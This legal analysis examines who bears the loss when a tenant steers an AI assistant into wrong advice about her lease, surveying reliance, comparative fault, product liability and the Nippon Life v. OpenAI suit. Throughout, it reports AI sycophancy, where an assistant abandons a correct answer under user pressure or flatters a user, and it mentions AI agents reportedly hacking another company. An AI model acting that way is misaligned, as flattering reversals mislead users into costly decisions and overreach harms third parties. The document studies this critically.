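In a recent English case, the two directors of a wine investment company ran it as a Ponzi scheme and lied to its auditor, Crowe. They said that cash was on deposit with a Bermudan company, which in fact had no bank account. Crowe admitted that it should have been more sceptical. Highley and Muscutt (2026), in *Auditors' duties clarified*, report that the judge awarded damages for only one of the seven audits and halved them because of the company's own fault, leaving about £102,000.

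The same ruling, the High Court of Justice's *The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme Limited (In Liquidation) v Crowe UK LLP* (2026), repeats that if a company already knows the true position, its auditor's failure to report it does not cause the loss. A tenant who knew that the break would fail, and wanted a document to show her landlord, would lose on that ground alone. The tenant in variant C heard the right answer but did not believe it, so she did not know it in this sense.

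### What a taxpayer has to disclose

American tax law defines good-faith reliance on advice fairly precisely. A taxpayer who carelessly underpays can owe a penalty, usually 20% of the shortfall, but avoids it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Following professional advice can be enough to show both.

The leading decision is the U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue* (2000). Medical practices had deducted contributions to employee benefit plans that far exceeded the cost of the ordinary life insurance the plans supplied. The Tax Adviser lists the court's three conditions for relying on advice: the adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, the taxpayer must have provided the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer must have relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment. The doctors did not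 meet this test. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2002 and warned that people offered what looks like "a fabulous opportunity to avoid tax obligations" proceed at their own peril.

The test does not require the advice to be right. In *Recovery Group, Inc. v. Comm'r*, a company had written off the cost of a one-year agreement over one year when the law required fifteen. It owed the tax, but it avoided the penalty because it had relied on competent and fully informed professionals. By contrast, investors in plastics recycling schemes had to pay penalties because their adviser knew nothing about plastics recycling, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

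United States v. Boyle (1985) explains why clients may rely on an expert adviser. An executor had left a tax return to his lawyer, who filed it three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because anybody can check a deadline. But it said that on questions of substantive law, making clients seek second opinions "would nullify the very purpose of seeking the advice of a presumed expert". In the tenant's question about her lease, the meaning of the break clause is a matter for an expert, but she can check for herself whether she has paid her rent.

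The condition about information is directly relevant to variant D. Treasury regulations deny the defence to a taxpayer who fails to disclose a fact that she knows, or reasonably should know, to be relevant. The omission can count against her even if she never admits to hiding anything, but she isn't at fault for a gap that only an expert would have spotted.

A chatbot might not qualify as an adviser under these rules. The regulations describe advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person other than the taxpayer. In Bunney v. Commissioner, also decided in 2000, the Tax Court rejected an excuse based on software, writing that "tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs". Bunney's program did arithmetic on his entries, unlike an assistant that interprets a lease, but the government would still cite the case.

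### Asking until somebody says yes

Defendants accused of a crime or fraud that requires a guilty state of mind sometimes argue that a lawyer told them their conduct was legal. Under the classic statement of this advice-of-counsel defence, in Williamson v. United States (1908), the client must have sought the advice honestly, told the lawyer all the facts, and followed the advice believing it was correct. The defence fails if the client knew the conduct was illegal and used the lawyer's letter as cover.

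Raising the defence can also expose what a defendant's lawyers said. In United States v. Bilzerian (1991), a corporate raider charged with securities fraud wanted to testify that he had believed his conduct was lawful without revealing what his lawyers had told him. The appeal court ruled that such testimony would give the prosecution access to those conversations. A defendant who was told "no" by one lawyer and "yes" by the next therefore risks the jury learning about both answers. The tenant in variant C would face much the same risk, because her chat log contains the correct answer she rejected.

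Opinion shopping means looking for an adviser because of the answer they will give. Seeking a second opinion is otherwise legitimate, and courts often blame people for not getting one. American securities rules expose opinion shopping by requiring a listed company that changes auditors to disclose certain earlier consultations with the new firm and past disagreements with the old one. Congress evidently thought pressure could sway professionals, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 goes further and makes it unlawful for directors and officers to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts misleading.

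An adviser's interest in the answer can also defeat the client's defence. In Canal Corp. v. Commissioner (2010), a company paid its accountants $800,000 for an opinion that a large deal was tax-free, with the fee due only if the deal closed. The Tax Court held that this conflict of interest made it unreasonable for the company to rely on the opinion, and upheld a penalty of more than $36 million.

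### A test drawn from these cases

Judges in these disputes repeatedly consider whether the client withheld or misstated something that she knew, or should have known, to be relevant. They distinguish a client who pressed for a conclusion without offering a new reason from one who only said what she was hoping for. They also consider whether resisting that influence was part of the adviser's job, as it usually is. An auditor must be sceptical of management, and the American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. Resisting the client's influence is not part of the job when she has asked a lawyer only to argue her side.

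Suppose first that the tenant had consulted a human solicitor.

| Variant | What the tenant did | What the solicitor should have done | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Gave all the facts and said she hoped for a yes | Disregarded the hope | She recovers in full |
| C | Objected to correct advice, with no new fact, until it changed | Stood by the advice | She recovers, perhaps with a reduction |
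| D | Left out the arrears | Asked whether she owed anything | It depends on whether she should have known that arrears mattered |
| E | Asked for her side of the argument only | Argued her side | She recovers nothing |

The result in Variant C is the most open to dispute. The solicitor could argue that the tenant, like the broker who vouched for the embezzler, contributed to the failure to report the truth. But unlike the broker, the tenant gave her adviser no false information. She could also use the dental comparison from Illinois to argue that clients commonly want a particular answer and that an independent adviser is there to correct for it. A court that accepted this argument would not reduce her damages. A court that followed the Australian approach might still find that a reasonable person would have wondered why the advice had changed.

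In variant D, a solicitor would find it hard to excuse not asking about rent, because the clause makes payment a condition. If the tenant had been asked and lied, her position would be worse and much closer to that of Austrust, which gave an assurance that the piggery was safe.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The adviser in the table has a professional duty. A solicitor who abandons a correct opinion breaches that duty, and her firm is liable for the breach. When an AI assistant gives way, nobody at the company has decided that it should, and the software has no legal duty to the tenant. A court therefore has to decide whether the company took on responsibility for resisting the tenant's pressure. That is easy to decide if the website advertised impartial opinions on leases. If the product is a general assistant whose terms tell users not to rely on it, the company can say that it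 never offered independent judgment. The tenant could reply that OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o episode, which suggests that developers themselves regard resisting users as part of what the product should do.

The weakness also has a different cause. Employers don't generally train solicitors to give in to clients, but a developer that tunes a model on users' approval can strengthen its tendency to agree, as Shapira and colleagues showed. An accounting firm that paid its staff by client satisfaction scores would get little sympathy if it blamed a client for seeming hopeful. The company in Canal Corp. lost because it knew how it was paying its adviser, whereas the tenant doesn't know how the assistant was trained.

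In the audit cases, the client's carelessness was often plain, but the accountant struggled to show that it had affected the audit. A chatbot provider may be able to show easily that the user's wording changed the answer, by running the question again without it. But it will struggle to show that the user was careless. A court that applied the New York test mechanically could hold a passing "I'm hoping for a yes" against the tenant in variant B because it contributed to the false answer. The test also requires negligence, however, and she was not negligent unless she had reason to expect that mentioning her hope would affect the answer.

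A human adviser who is only humouring a client often shows it with a sigh or a reluctant "well, if you put it like that". A user who steers an AI may well get no such warning, since people often take an agreeable AI for an objective one, as Cheng and colleagues found.

Providers can reasonably reply that users know they are talking to a machine with no licence to lose and no insurer behind it. The tenant chose it because it cost $20 a month, when a solicitor would have charged $500. On this view, the law lets clients rely on professionals because of their training and discipline, and someone who does without those safeguards should be more careful. The tax rules support this argument, since a taxpayer who relies on an unqualified adviser fails the first condition even if she was honest.

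The reply is a good argument that the tenant should have doubted the assistant's accuracy, but a weaker one that she should have known her own wording could skew its answer. People who know they are dealing with a machine may expect it to be unaffected by their wishes, as a calculator is, and so word their questions less carefully. The tenant's position will weaken as public knowledge of sycophancy spreads, and a lawyer or software engineer could hardly claim ignorance of it now. In variant C the reply is stronger, because she could see that the facts had not changed.

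## How is the loss divided when both sides were careless?

Suppose a court finds that the provider was careless to offer an assistant that changes its assessment under pressure, and that the tenant was careless to press it and then act on the result. Both helped to cause the $100,000 loss. How much she recovers depends largely on where she sues, because legal systems disagree about how much a claimant's own carelessness should reduce her damages.

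### From a complete bar to a percentage

English courts once denied all compensation to claimants whose own carelessness contributed to their loss, a rule known as contributory negligence. In Butterfield v Forrester (1809), a man had left a pole across part of a road, and a rider who galloped into it lost his claim because a more careful rider would have seen it. The rule still applies in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, and to most claims in Washington, D.C. Maryland's highest court refused to abandon it in 2013.

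Nearly every other American state uses comparative fault. The jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's damages fall by her percentage. About a dozen states, including California and New York, apply this rule however large her share is, which lawyers call pure comparative fault. The others set a limit. Under a 50% bar, she recovers nothing if her share is 50% or more, and under a 51% bar, she recovers nothing if her share is more than 50%. Florida moved from pure comparative fault to a 51% bar for most negligence claims in 2023.

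The Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 ended the rule in England that claimants who were partly at fault recovered nothing. A court now reduces damages by whatever it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility, and the Act sets no level of fault above which a claim fails. The UKJT's final statement, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, describes contributory negligence as "never a complete defence".

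The table shows how much of her $100,000 the tenant would recover. The English column assumes that the judge reduces her damages by exactly her share of the responsibility.

| Tenant's share | Complete bar | 50% bar | 51% bar | Pure comparative fault | English 1945 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 55% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

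In a state with a 50% bar, a jury that raises the tenant's share of the fault from 49% to 50% costs her $51,000. Nobody can judge fault that precisely, so the thresholds matter most in cases like variant C, where a jury could easily put her share near 50%. Under that rule, the provider only has to persuade the jury that she was about as much to blame as it was to defeat her claim.

### How a court arrives at a percentage

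Under section 8 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, juries should weigh how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how strong the causal link was between that conduct and the harm. Blameworthiness depends on how risky the conduct was and whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it. English judges weigh much the same factors under the 1945 Act, according to the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes.

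A person can contribute heavily to an error without being at fault. In variant B the tenant's hope for a yes may have tipped the answer, but she did nothing wrong by mentioning it. Her share should be zero, because the law assigns a share only to people who were at fault. In variant C she bears some of the blame as well as some of the causal responsibility, since she knew she had rejected a different answer. In variant D the missing arrears explain nearly the whole error, and her share depends on whether she should have known that they mattered. How much a few typed words contributed to an answer is a technical question, and a jury without technical evidence will decide it by impression.

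In the earlier driving-route example, the route crosses soft tidal sands, and the driver, who knew of the likely hazard, claims the cost of recovering the stuck vehicle. The UKJT would reduce the damages even though the driver is a non-commercial user. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the example in full. The UKJT added its discussion of contributory negligence between the January 2026 draft and the July final version.

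The tenant resembles this driver in only some of the variants. In variant A, she knew that a mistake would be expensive but had no reason to think the advice was wrong. In variant C, the assistant told her about the hazard and then told her it was not there. Unlike a driver looking at the sand, she could not see for herself whether two months' arrears defeated a break clause.

Two more of the UKJT's examples count more clearly against the tenant. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT would expect a reduction in damages where a user ignored a system's instructions or warnings, or failed to intervene when errors first emerged. If a system reverses its assessment without any new fact, that is arguably an error emerging. In *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, the solicitors Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) identify the type of user and the level of verification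 as the main themes of the UKJT's discussion, and she verified nothing.

Running a shop helps her establish a claim in the United States, because section 552 of the Restatement protects people who rely on information in a business transaction. In England, however, the UKJT thinks being in business makes a finding of contributory negligence more likely.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes basing the user's share of the loss on what the system showed her. Developers should display how uncertain a recommendation is and where it came from. A user who bypasses those signals would bear comparative fault, but responsibility would shift to the developer if the interface concealed the uncertainty. Yao applies this to Mata v. Avianca, the New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers would bear most of the blame if the system had labelled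 the citations as unverified text, but the developer might also be liable if the system had presented them as retrieved authorities.

No court has adopted the proposal, and it needs an addition to cover users who steer the system toward an answer. A confidence score shows how likely the answer is to be wrong, but not that the tenant's own insistence produced it. A more useful warning in variant C would be "I am changing my answer, although nothing you have added changes the lease." A tenant who handed back her keys after reading that should bear a large share of the loss.

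### Why false statements are harder to apportion

A pedestrian who steps into the road without looking still has a claim against a speeding driver, and the jury compares their fault. In negligent misstatement, the claimant must first show that her reliance was reasonable, so the court judges her care before comparing fault. Section 552A of the Restatement (Second) denies any recovery to a person who was negligent in relying on the statement. In a state that follows it strictly, the tenant recovers nothing (the table's "complete bar" column), even if the state compares fault in every other kind of negligence case.

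The Supreme Court of Florida chose to divide the loss by comparing each side's fault in *Gilchrist Timber v. ITT Rayonier, Inc* (1997). A timber company had bought 22,641 acres from ITT, planning to cut the trees and sell some of the land for houses. ITT had given it a year-old appraisal that listed the land as zoned for agriculture, which allowed houses, but most of it was zoned for preservation, which did not. A jury found for the buyer, but the federal trial judge overrode the verdict. The federal appeals court then asked the Florida court whether a buyer could recover if an investigation would have exposed the mistake.

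The court answered that the buyer could recover damages, but that its own carelessness would reduce them. It saw no reason to treat careless statements differently from other carelessness. A recipient of information has to check only what a reasonable person in its position would check. The court thought ITT could legitimately blame the buyer if the buyer had never mentioned its plan to build houses and had not verified the zoning. Failing to mention the plan resembles variant D, in which the tenant leaves out the fact that would have changed the answer.

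In 1997 the court counted at least thirteen states that compared fault in these cases and five that did not. Courts applying the law of Illinois and California were among the five. The older, harsher approach could still matter to chatbot cases, because Nippon Life has sued OpenAI in Illinois and the bridal designer's suit is in California.

Comparing fault affects whether a judge can end the case without trial, as well as how much the claimant receives. In Counsel Stack's *Newbern v. Mansbach*, a 2001 Florida appeal, a judge had ended a claim without trial because the buyers could have found a federal coastal designation in public records. The appeal court held that this was wrong. If a careless failure to check only reduces damages, a jury normally has to decide by how much. Under the trial judge's approach, a provider sued by the tenant could end the case by pointing to the lease in her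 own files.

English law is more generous to some claimants, such as the misled shop tenant in *Gran Gelato Ltd v Richcliff (Group) Ltd and others*, a High Court case reported by Estates Gazette. An ice-cream company took a sublease of a shop in Knightsbridge for almost ten years. Its solicitors asked whether any rights in the superior leases could interfere with its use of the shop, and the landlord's solicitors replied, "Not to the Lessor's knowledge." Both superior leases contained break clauses, which the owner used to end them after about five years.

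Sir Donald Nicholls held that the 1945 Act applied to the claim for misrepresentation, but he refused to reduce the damages and awarded £25,304. The company could have made other enquiries, but it had done what the landlord intended by accepting the answer and signing. On that reasoning, the operator of a property website that invites tenants to ask about their leases could not easily blame a tenant for believing the reply. The provider of a general assistant whose terms tell users not to rely on it has a better argument, because it can say that it never intended the tenant to act on the answer alone.

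In *Odyssey Cinemas Limited v Village Theatres Three Limited* (2010), the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland confirmed that a claimant's fault can reduce damages for negligent misrepresentation. A cinema operator had taken an underlease without learning the full history of noise from a bar and nightclub below. Its solicitors had received a sheet mentioning recent complaints but had not passed it on. The trial judge counted this against the operator, but the appeal court held that this was wrong. It added that fault was unlikely to affect the damages anyway, because the other side had also broken a strict contractual promise to answer accurately. A tenant whose contract with a website promises accurate answers therefore has reason to sue on that promise first.

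### Deceit removes the reduction

A claimant's carelessness does not reduce her damages if the defendant lied to her. The House of Lords settled this in Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping (2002), described in Law Gazette's *Banking law*. A seller had shipped bitumen too late to be paid under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay when it receives specified documents. The seller's managing director and the shipowner agreed to backdate the shipping document, and Standard Chartered paid $1,155,000.

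The bank had itself accepted other documents after the deadline, then claimed reimbursement from another bank by writing that they had arrived in time. Lord Hoffmann found it careless but refused to reduce its damages, because the 1945 Act allows a reduction only for fault that would once have been a defence at common law, and a victim's carelessness was never a defence to deceit. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation by Company Director*, a summary of the case, quotes him on the victim's other mistakes: "The law simply ignores the other reasons why he paid."

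Florida draws the same distinction between negligent and intentional misrepresentation. Its Supreme Court had earlier reasoned that when a court must choose between them, "negligence is less objectionable than fraud". A tenant who was 55% at fault would therefore recover nothing for a careless statement under Florida's present rule, but the full $100,000 for a deliberate one. That gives claimants a strong reason to allege intent, and the bridal designer's suit against OpenAI alleges both torts.

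Few cases in which the user steered the system will meet the test for deceit. In one that did, such as that of the assistant instructed to reassure tenants in order to sell them a moving service, the tenant's insistence would not affect how much she recovered, provided she had believed the answer.

### Counting the same steering three times

A provider in variant C can use the tenant's insistence at three points in one lawsuit. It can argue that she had no right to trust an answer she had pushed the system to give, and that her insistence, not the provider's training methods, caused the wrong answer. If both arguments fail, it can ask for a large reduction in her damages because she insisted.

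A court may consider the same fact on several questions, but it should not reduce the tenant's award more than once for the same fault. Suppose a judge awards her half of a $100,000 loss because her insistence was half the cause, then cuts that award by 30% because insisting was careless. She receives $35,000, although either finding alone would have left her with at least $50,000.

The ordinary rule on causation prevents this if courts apply it strictly. Courts ask whether the loss would have happened without the provider's breach, and the answer is yes or no. If a carefully built assistant would have kept to its correct first answer, the breach caused the whole loss. Her insistence doesn't change that, because the missing precaution was meant to keep the assistant from giving in to insistence. But if her insistence shows that she would have left whatever the assistant told her, she has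 no claim, so there are no damages to reduce. Courts should consider how strongly each side contributed to the loss only at the last stage, when they divide it.

The overlap between reliance and apportionment is harder to remove. If any careless reliance counts as unreasonable, the user's carelessness defeats the whole claim, as it could before Parliament changed the rule in 1945. A court can avoid this by treating reliance as unreasonable only when no sensible person would have trusted the statement, and reducing damages by a percentage for lesser carelessness. Providers have a serious objection, based on Steel v NRAM, that they owed no duty if they could not reasonably expect the reliance. The objection works well for a general assistant that warns against relying on its legal answers, but badly for a website that sells help with leases.

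In the Grant Thornton case, the UK Supreme Court decided the scope of the auditors' duty separately, before it halved the building society's damages. If a court accepted that the tenant's reliance was reasonable even though she had pressed the AI, it would need to find some other carelessness, such as never asking the landlord's agent what she owed, before reducing her damages.

### When one defendant cannot pay

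Suppose that, instead of dealing with a single provider, the tenant used a property website built on another company's model. A jury puts 30% of the fault on her, 50% on the model's developer and 20% on the website, which is insolvent. A separate set of rules determines how much of her $70,000 in damages she collects.

Under joint and several liability, each defendant is liable for the whole $70,000. She collects it all from the developer, which can then bring a contribution claim against the website for its $20,000 share but may not recover it because the website is insolvent. Under several liability, each defendant is liable only for its own share, so she collects $50,000 from the developer and goes without the website's $20,000.

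The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, divides the missing $20,000 between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The tenant's fault and the developer's are in the ratio 30 to 50, so she bears $7,500 of the $20,000, the developer pays $12,500 more, and she collects $62,500 in total.

Many states mix these rules. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, so the tenant would collect the full $70,000 there. Texas makes a defendant pay for others only if its own share exceeds 50%, and this developer would fall just short. Florida's statute at the time of Gilchrist made a defendant pay for others if its share at least equalled the claimant's. Had the jury there put the tenant at 40%, the developer at 35% and the website at 25%, her steering would have reduced her award to $60,000 and also freed the developer from paying the website's share,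 so she would have collected only $35,000.

She could still claim in the website's bankruptcy, but secured lenders are usually paid before people with ordinary damages claims, and a small property website may have little left after that.

In England the tenant could claim the whole reduced sum from any liable party. That party could then seek a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that pays a patient and then recovers from the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, unless its contract with the developer prevents or limits the claim.

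The 1978 Act helps only if the developer was also liable to the injured person. If a foundation model developer makes no statement to a website's visitors, as the UKJT thinks, the tenant may have nobody to sue except the insolvent website. The ice-cream company in Gran Gelato sued the landlord's solicitors as well as the landlord, because the landlord might have been unable to pay. The judge held that the solicitors owed the company no duty, since the landlord already owed it an equivalent one. A developer could make the same argument, and if it succeeded, the tenant would have a claim only against the insolvent website.

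Several careless companies can also blame one another. Suppose a developer trained the model on user approval, the website told the model to encourage tenants, and a hosting company switched off extended reasoning to save money. If any two of these were enough to reverse the answer, each company could say that the answer would have been wrong even without its own breach. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UKJT sees no reason in principle why English courts could not apply an existing exception, under which the tenant would have to prove only that each breach materially contributed to her loss.

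### What California's AB 316 leaves open

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) stops companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but not from blaming the user.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, acknowledged that no defendant had yet won with this defence and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence of other people's fault. The committee replied that defendants could still rebut the claimant's case, and the Senate later added an express clarification, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final text, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants keep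 every other affirmative defence and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The tenant is such a person, so under AB 316 the company may still argue that she made the assistant reverse itself, but not that the assistant did so on its own. The two arguments can be hard to separate, because a provider's explanation will often be that the user objected and the model reacted in a way nobody had planned. A judge could admit evidence of what she typed and how the company tested its assistant, without letting the company argue that the machine was responsible.

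AB 316 matters most where defendants pay only their own shares of the loss. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the AI, nobody would pay that part. Because the statute bars defendants from blaming the AI, the jury must divide all of the fault among people and companies. Yao points out that the statute does not say how.

It also does not create a right to reduced damages where California law had none. California applies pure comparative fault to ordinary negligence, but in Carroll v. Gava (1979) one of its appeal courts refused to compare fault in a misrepresentation case. Because of that decision, the Supreme Court of Florida listed California among the states that do not compare fault in such cases. If California courts still follow Carroll, a chatbot user there who sues for negligent misrepresentation will recover either everything or nothing, depending on whether her reliance was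 justified.

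## Is a system that agrees too easily defective?

In a negligent misstatement claim, the tenant can lose because she insisted on the answer, before the judge looks at how the developer built the assistant. In a product liability claim, the judge starts with the product and asks whether it has a design defect, meaning a design that made it unreasonably dangerous. In most American states, the user's own carelessness reduces her damages without ending the claim, so the design argument is attractive to anyone who pushed a chatbot toward the answer that hurt them.

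### Pressure as ordinary use

Manufacturers have to design for how people actually use their products, including some uses nobody recommends. In Larsen v. General Motors (1968), a driver hurt in a head-on crash blamed his car's design, and GM argued that crashing was not an intended use of its cars. A federal appeals court held that crashes are a foreseeable part of driving, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

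A user steering the system toward an answer is at least as foreseeable as a car crash. People who ask for advice usually want a particular answer, and many say so. Providers even invite pushback by telling users in their terms to check the output. Since the GPT-4o withdrawal, developers have known that training on user approval can make a system agree too easily. A developer that still sells an assistant that drops a correct answer at the first objection is in much the same position as GM.

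This argument covers variants B and C. In variant E the tenant asks for one side of the case and gets it, so the product has worked. In variant D she has applied no pressure, so she would have to argue instead that an assistant for leases should ask about arrears.

### Two tests for a bad design

American courts mostly use two tests for design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and the Third Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. California uses both tests but makes the risk-utility test easier for claimants. Its standard jury instruction requires the claimant to prove only that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The manufacturer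 must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

The tenant can argue that no ordinary user expects an assistant to withdraw a correct reading of a lease because she sounded disappointed. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described an agreeable AI as objective, which supports her argument. But in Soule v. General Motors (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to products that people have definite expectations about from everyday experience. A developer will say that chatbots are too new for people to have such expectations. The test may also become harder for plaintiffs to meet as the public learns about sycophancy, so a company would, oddly, benefit from its product's flaw being widely known.

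Under the risk-utility test, the claimant needs to show an alternative design. Gringras, a Harvard public health researcher, points out in *Defensive AI*, an article on medical chatbots, that the same product sometimes already contains the better design. The models he tested gave full clinical information to people who presented themselves as physicians and hedged with everyone else. A similar argument is available for sycophancy, because the two models that Yang and colleagues retested stopped giving way on puzzles once they reasoned at length. A website that left extended reasoning off had a safer version of the same assistant available.

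The website could answer that long reasoning is slow and expensive and helped much less on personal choices. It could add that a fix can go too far. According to the commentary from Stanford Law School, an assistant that disagrees by reflex is as defective as one that agrees by reflex.

The tenant has a larger problem with both tests, because the Third Restatement's product rules cover harm to persons or property and she has lost only money. She probably could not use them, though the pastor who blames ChatGPT for a delayed diagnosis could. The tenant can still use the same evidence in negligence, since a developer that knew of a cheap, safer design and ignored it will struggle to show reasonable care.

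### Are a chatbot's words a product?

To claim that a chatbot is defective, even a claimant with a physical injury has to show that it is a product. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms are not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

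The leading decision on chatbots is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its chatbot characters, died by suicide. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed her claims for defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to Gringras, Conway treated the app as a product because it had a definite presence on the user's device and the company distributed it uniformly, like mass-produced goods. She did so only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas and expressions within it.

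Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia and four related cases, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling decided only that the claims could go forward, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of Conway's line, because the user encounters the defect only as words. Two older decisions from one federal appeals court show how a judge could rule either way. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms sued its publisher. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Ten years earlier, in Aetna v. Jeppesen, it had treated a printed chart for landing aircraft as a product after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. All the figures on the chart were correct, but its two drawings used different scales, and pilots could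 easily misread them.

The assistant in variant C resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. Like the encyclopedia, it conveys ideas to a reader. But its first answer shows that it had the right information, and its failure, like the chart's, was in what it did with that information for the person using it. A claimant would do better to focus the complaint on the assistant's tendency to follow the user's wishes, on any subject, than on one false sentence. Gringras adds that the publisher in the mushroom case had neither written nor edited the book, whereas a developer trains the system that writes every word.

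Ramakrishnan is open to treating AI models as products but thinks the case for doing so is weaker than many scholars suppose. A jury that follows a design-defect instruction looks at the finished product. If the developer has written a standing instruction to please the user, as the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI allege, jurors can reasonably call that a design. But much of a model's behavior comes from an automated search through billions of possible settings, and nobody chose the result. When a developer releases a model without checking for a tendency it never intended, the fault is in the testing, and asking jurors about "alternative designs" may distract them from that.

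### The insurer that sued OpenAI

Nippon Life v. OpenAI is the lawsuit closest to this dispute, although it contains no product liability claim. Nippon Life (2026) filed its complaint in federal court in Chicago on 4 March, and the account below is its version of events.

Graciela Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge her settlement, and he refused on 7 January. When she asked ChatGPT whether his reply was gaslighting, it agreed, on the grounds that he had invalidated her feelings and deflected responsibility. She filed the motion it drafted on 22 January. The judge denied it three weeks later, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

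Nippon counts 30 further filings in that case. In a second lawsuit, it counts 44 motions and similar papers, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a nonexistent decision, Carr v. Gateway. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000 and also wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

Nippon, the plaintiff, took no part in the conversation with ChatGPT, and Dela Torre is not a defendant, so the court does not have to decide whether she was entitled to trust ChatGPT or how far her leading question should reduce an award to her. A victory for Nippon would therefore have little bearing on the tenant's claim, although it would encourage her landlord to bring a claim like Nippon's if she filed dozens of hopeless motions against him.

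Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her misuse court procedure, and practised law without a licence. It connects these claims to sycophancy by alleging that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users talking so that the company could train its models on their data, and that this is why ChatGPT gave Dela Torre the help she wanted.

Nippon's account of her motives weakens this theory. To prove a misuse of court procedure, Nippon must show that she had an ulterior purpose, so it portrays her as driven by lasting anger. But the angrier she was, the less persuading she needed, and she had asked to reopen the settlement four days before her lawyer wrote the letter that ChatGPT judged. Nippon is more convincing when it argues that a layperson with injured hands could not have produced so many filings alone, but that argument rests on ChatGPT's ability to draft,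 which would have been the same if it had never flattered her.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) quotes OpenAI's main legal argument, which is that ChatGPT generates text by predicting the most appropriate sequence of words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require.

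Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. It said that OpenAI showed its intent in the way it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited Stanford scholars who find that AI agents show the persistence and strategy that courts usually take as signs of intent. OpenAI answered that the system would have to have "desired" the outcome. Nippon then cited OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its agents hacked into another company. In that account, OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal.

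OpenAI has the stronger argument on the claims that Nippon chose. Automated monitoring does not show that anyone at the company knew about one settlement in Illinois, and a general wish to keep users engaged is not the same as wanting this user to break this contract. The argument would not help OpenAI against a claim for negligence or defective design, which does not require proof that anyone meant harm. Nippon may have avoided a negligence claim because, like the shops near the California gas leak, it lost only money and had no relationship with the defendant. Kalish finds it strange that Nippon did not use a 1917 Illinois statute that bars corporations from practising law.

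The case was pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion has been reported since. The date when OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for legal advice matters to the case and is in dispute. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) gives October 2024, but the complaint gives 29 October 2025. If the complaint is right, Dela Torre did not break the ban when she asked about her lawyer's letter.

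### From an explanation to a court filing

In his Stanford commentary, Eran Kahana says he thinks judges should treat Nippon's complaint as a product liability case. He locates the defect using four stages, which run from a tailored explanation to a drafted document. The explanation needs no licence. In his view, legal advice begins at the second stage, when the system applies the law to the user's case, with or without flattery. Sycophancy occurs at the third. On Nippon's account, ChatGPT reached both of these stages in one answer, when it assessed the lawyer's letter and gave the assessment Dela Torre hoped for. The motion to reopen was the fourth stage.

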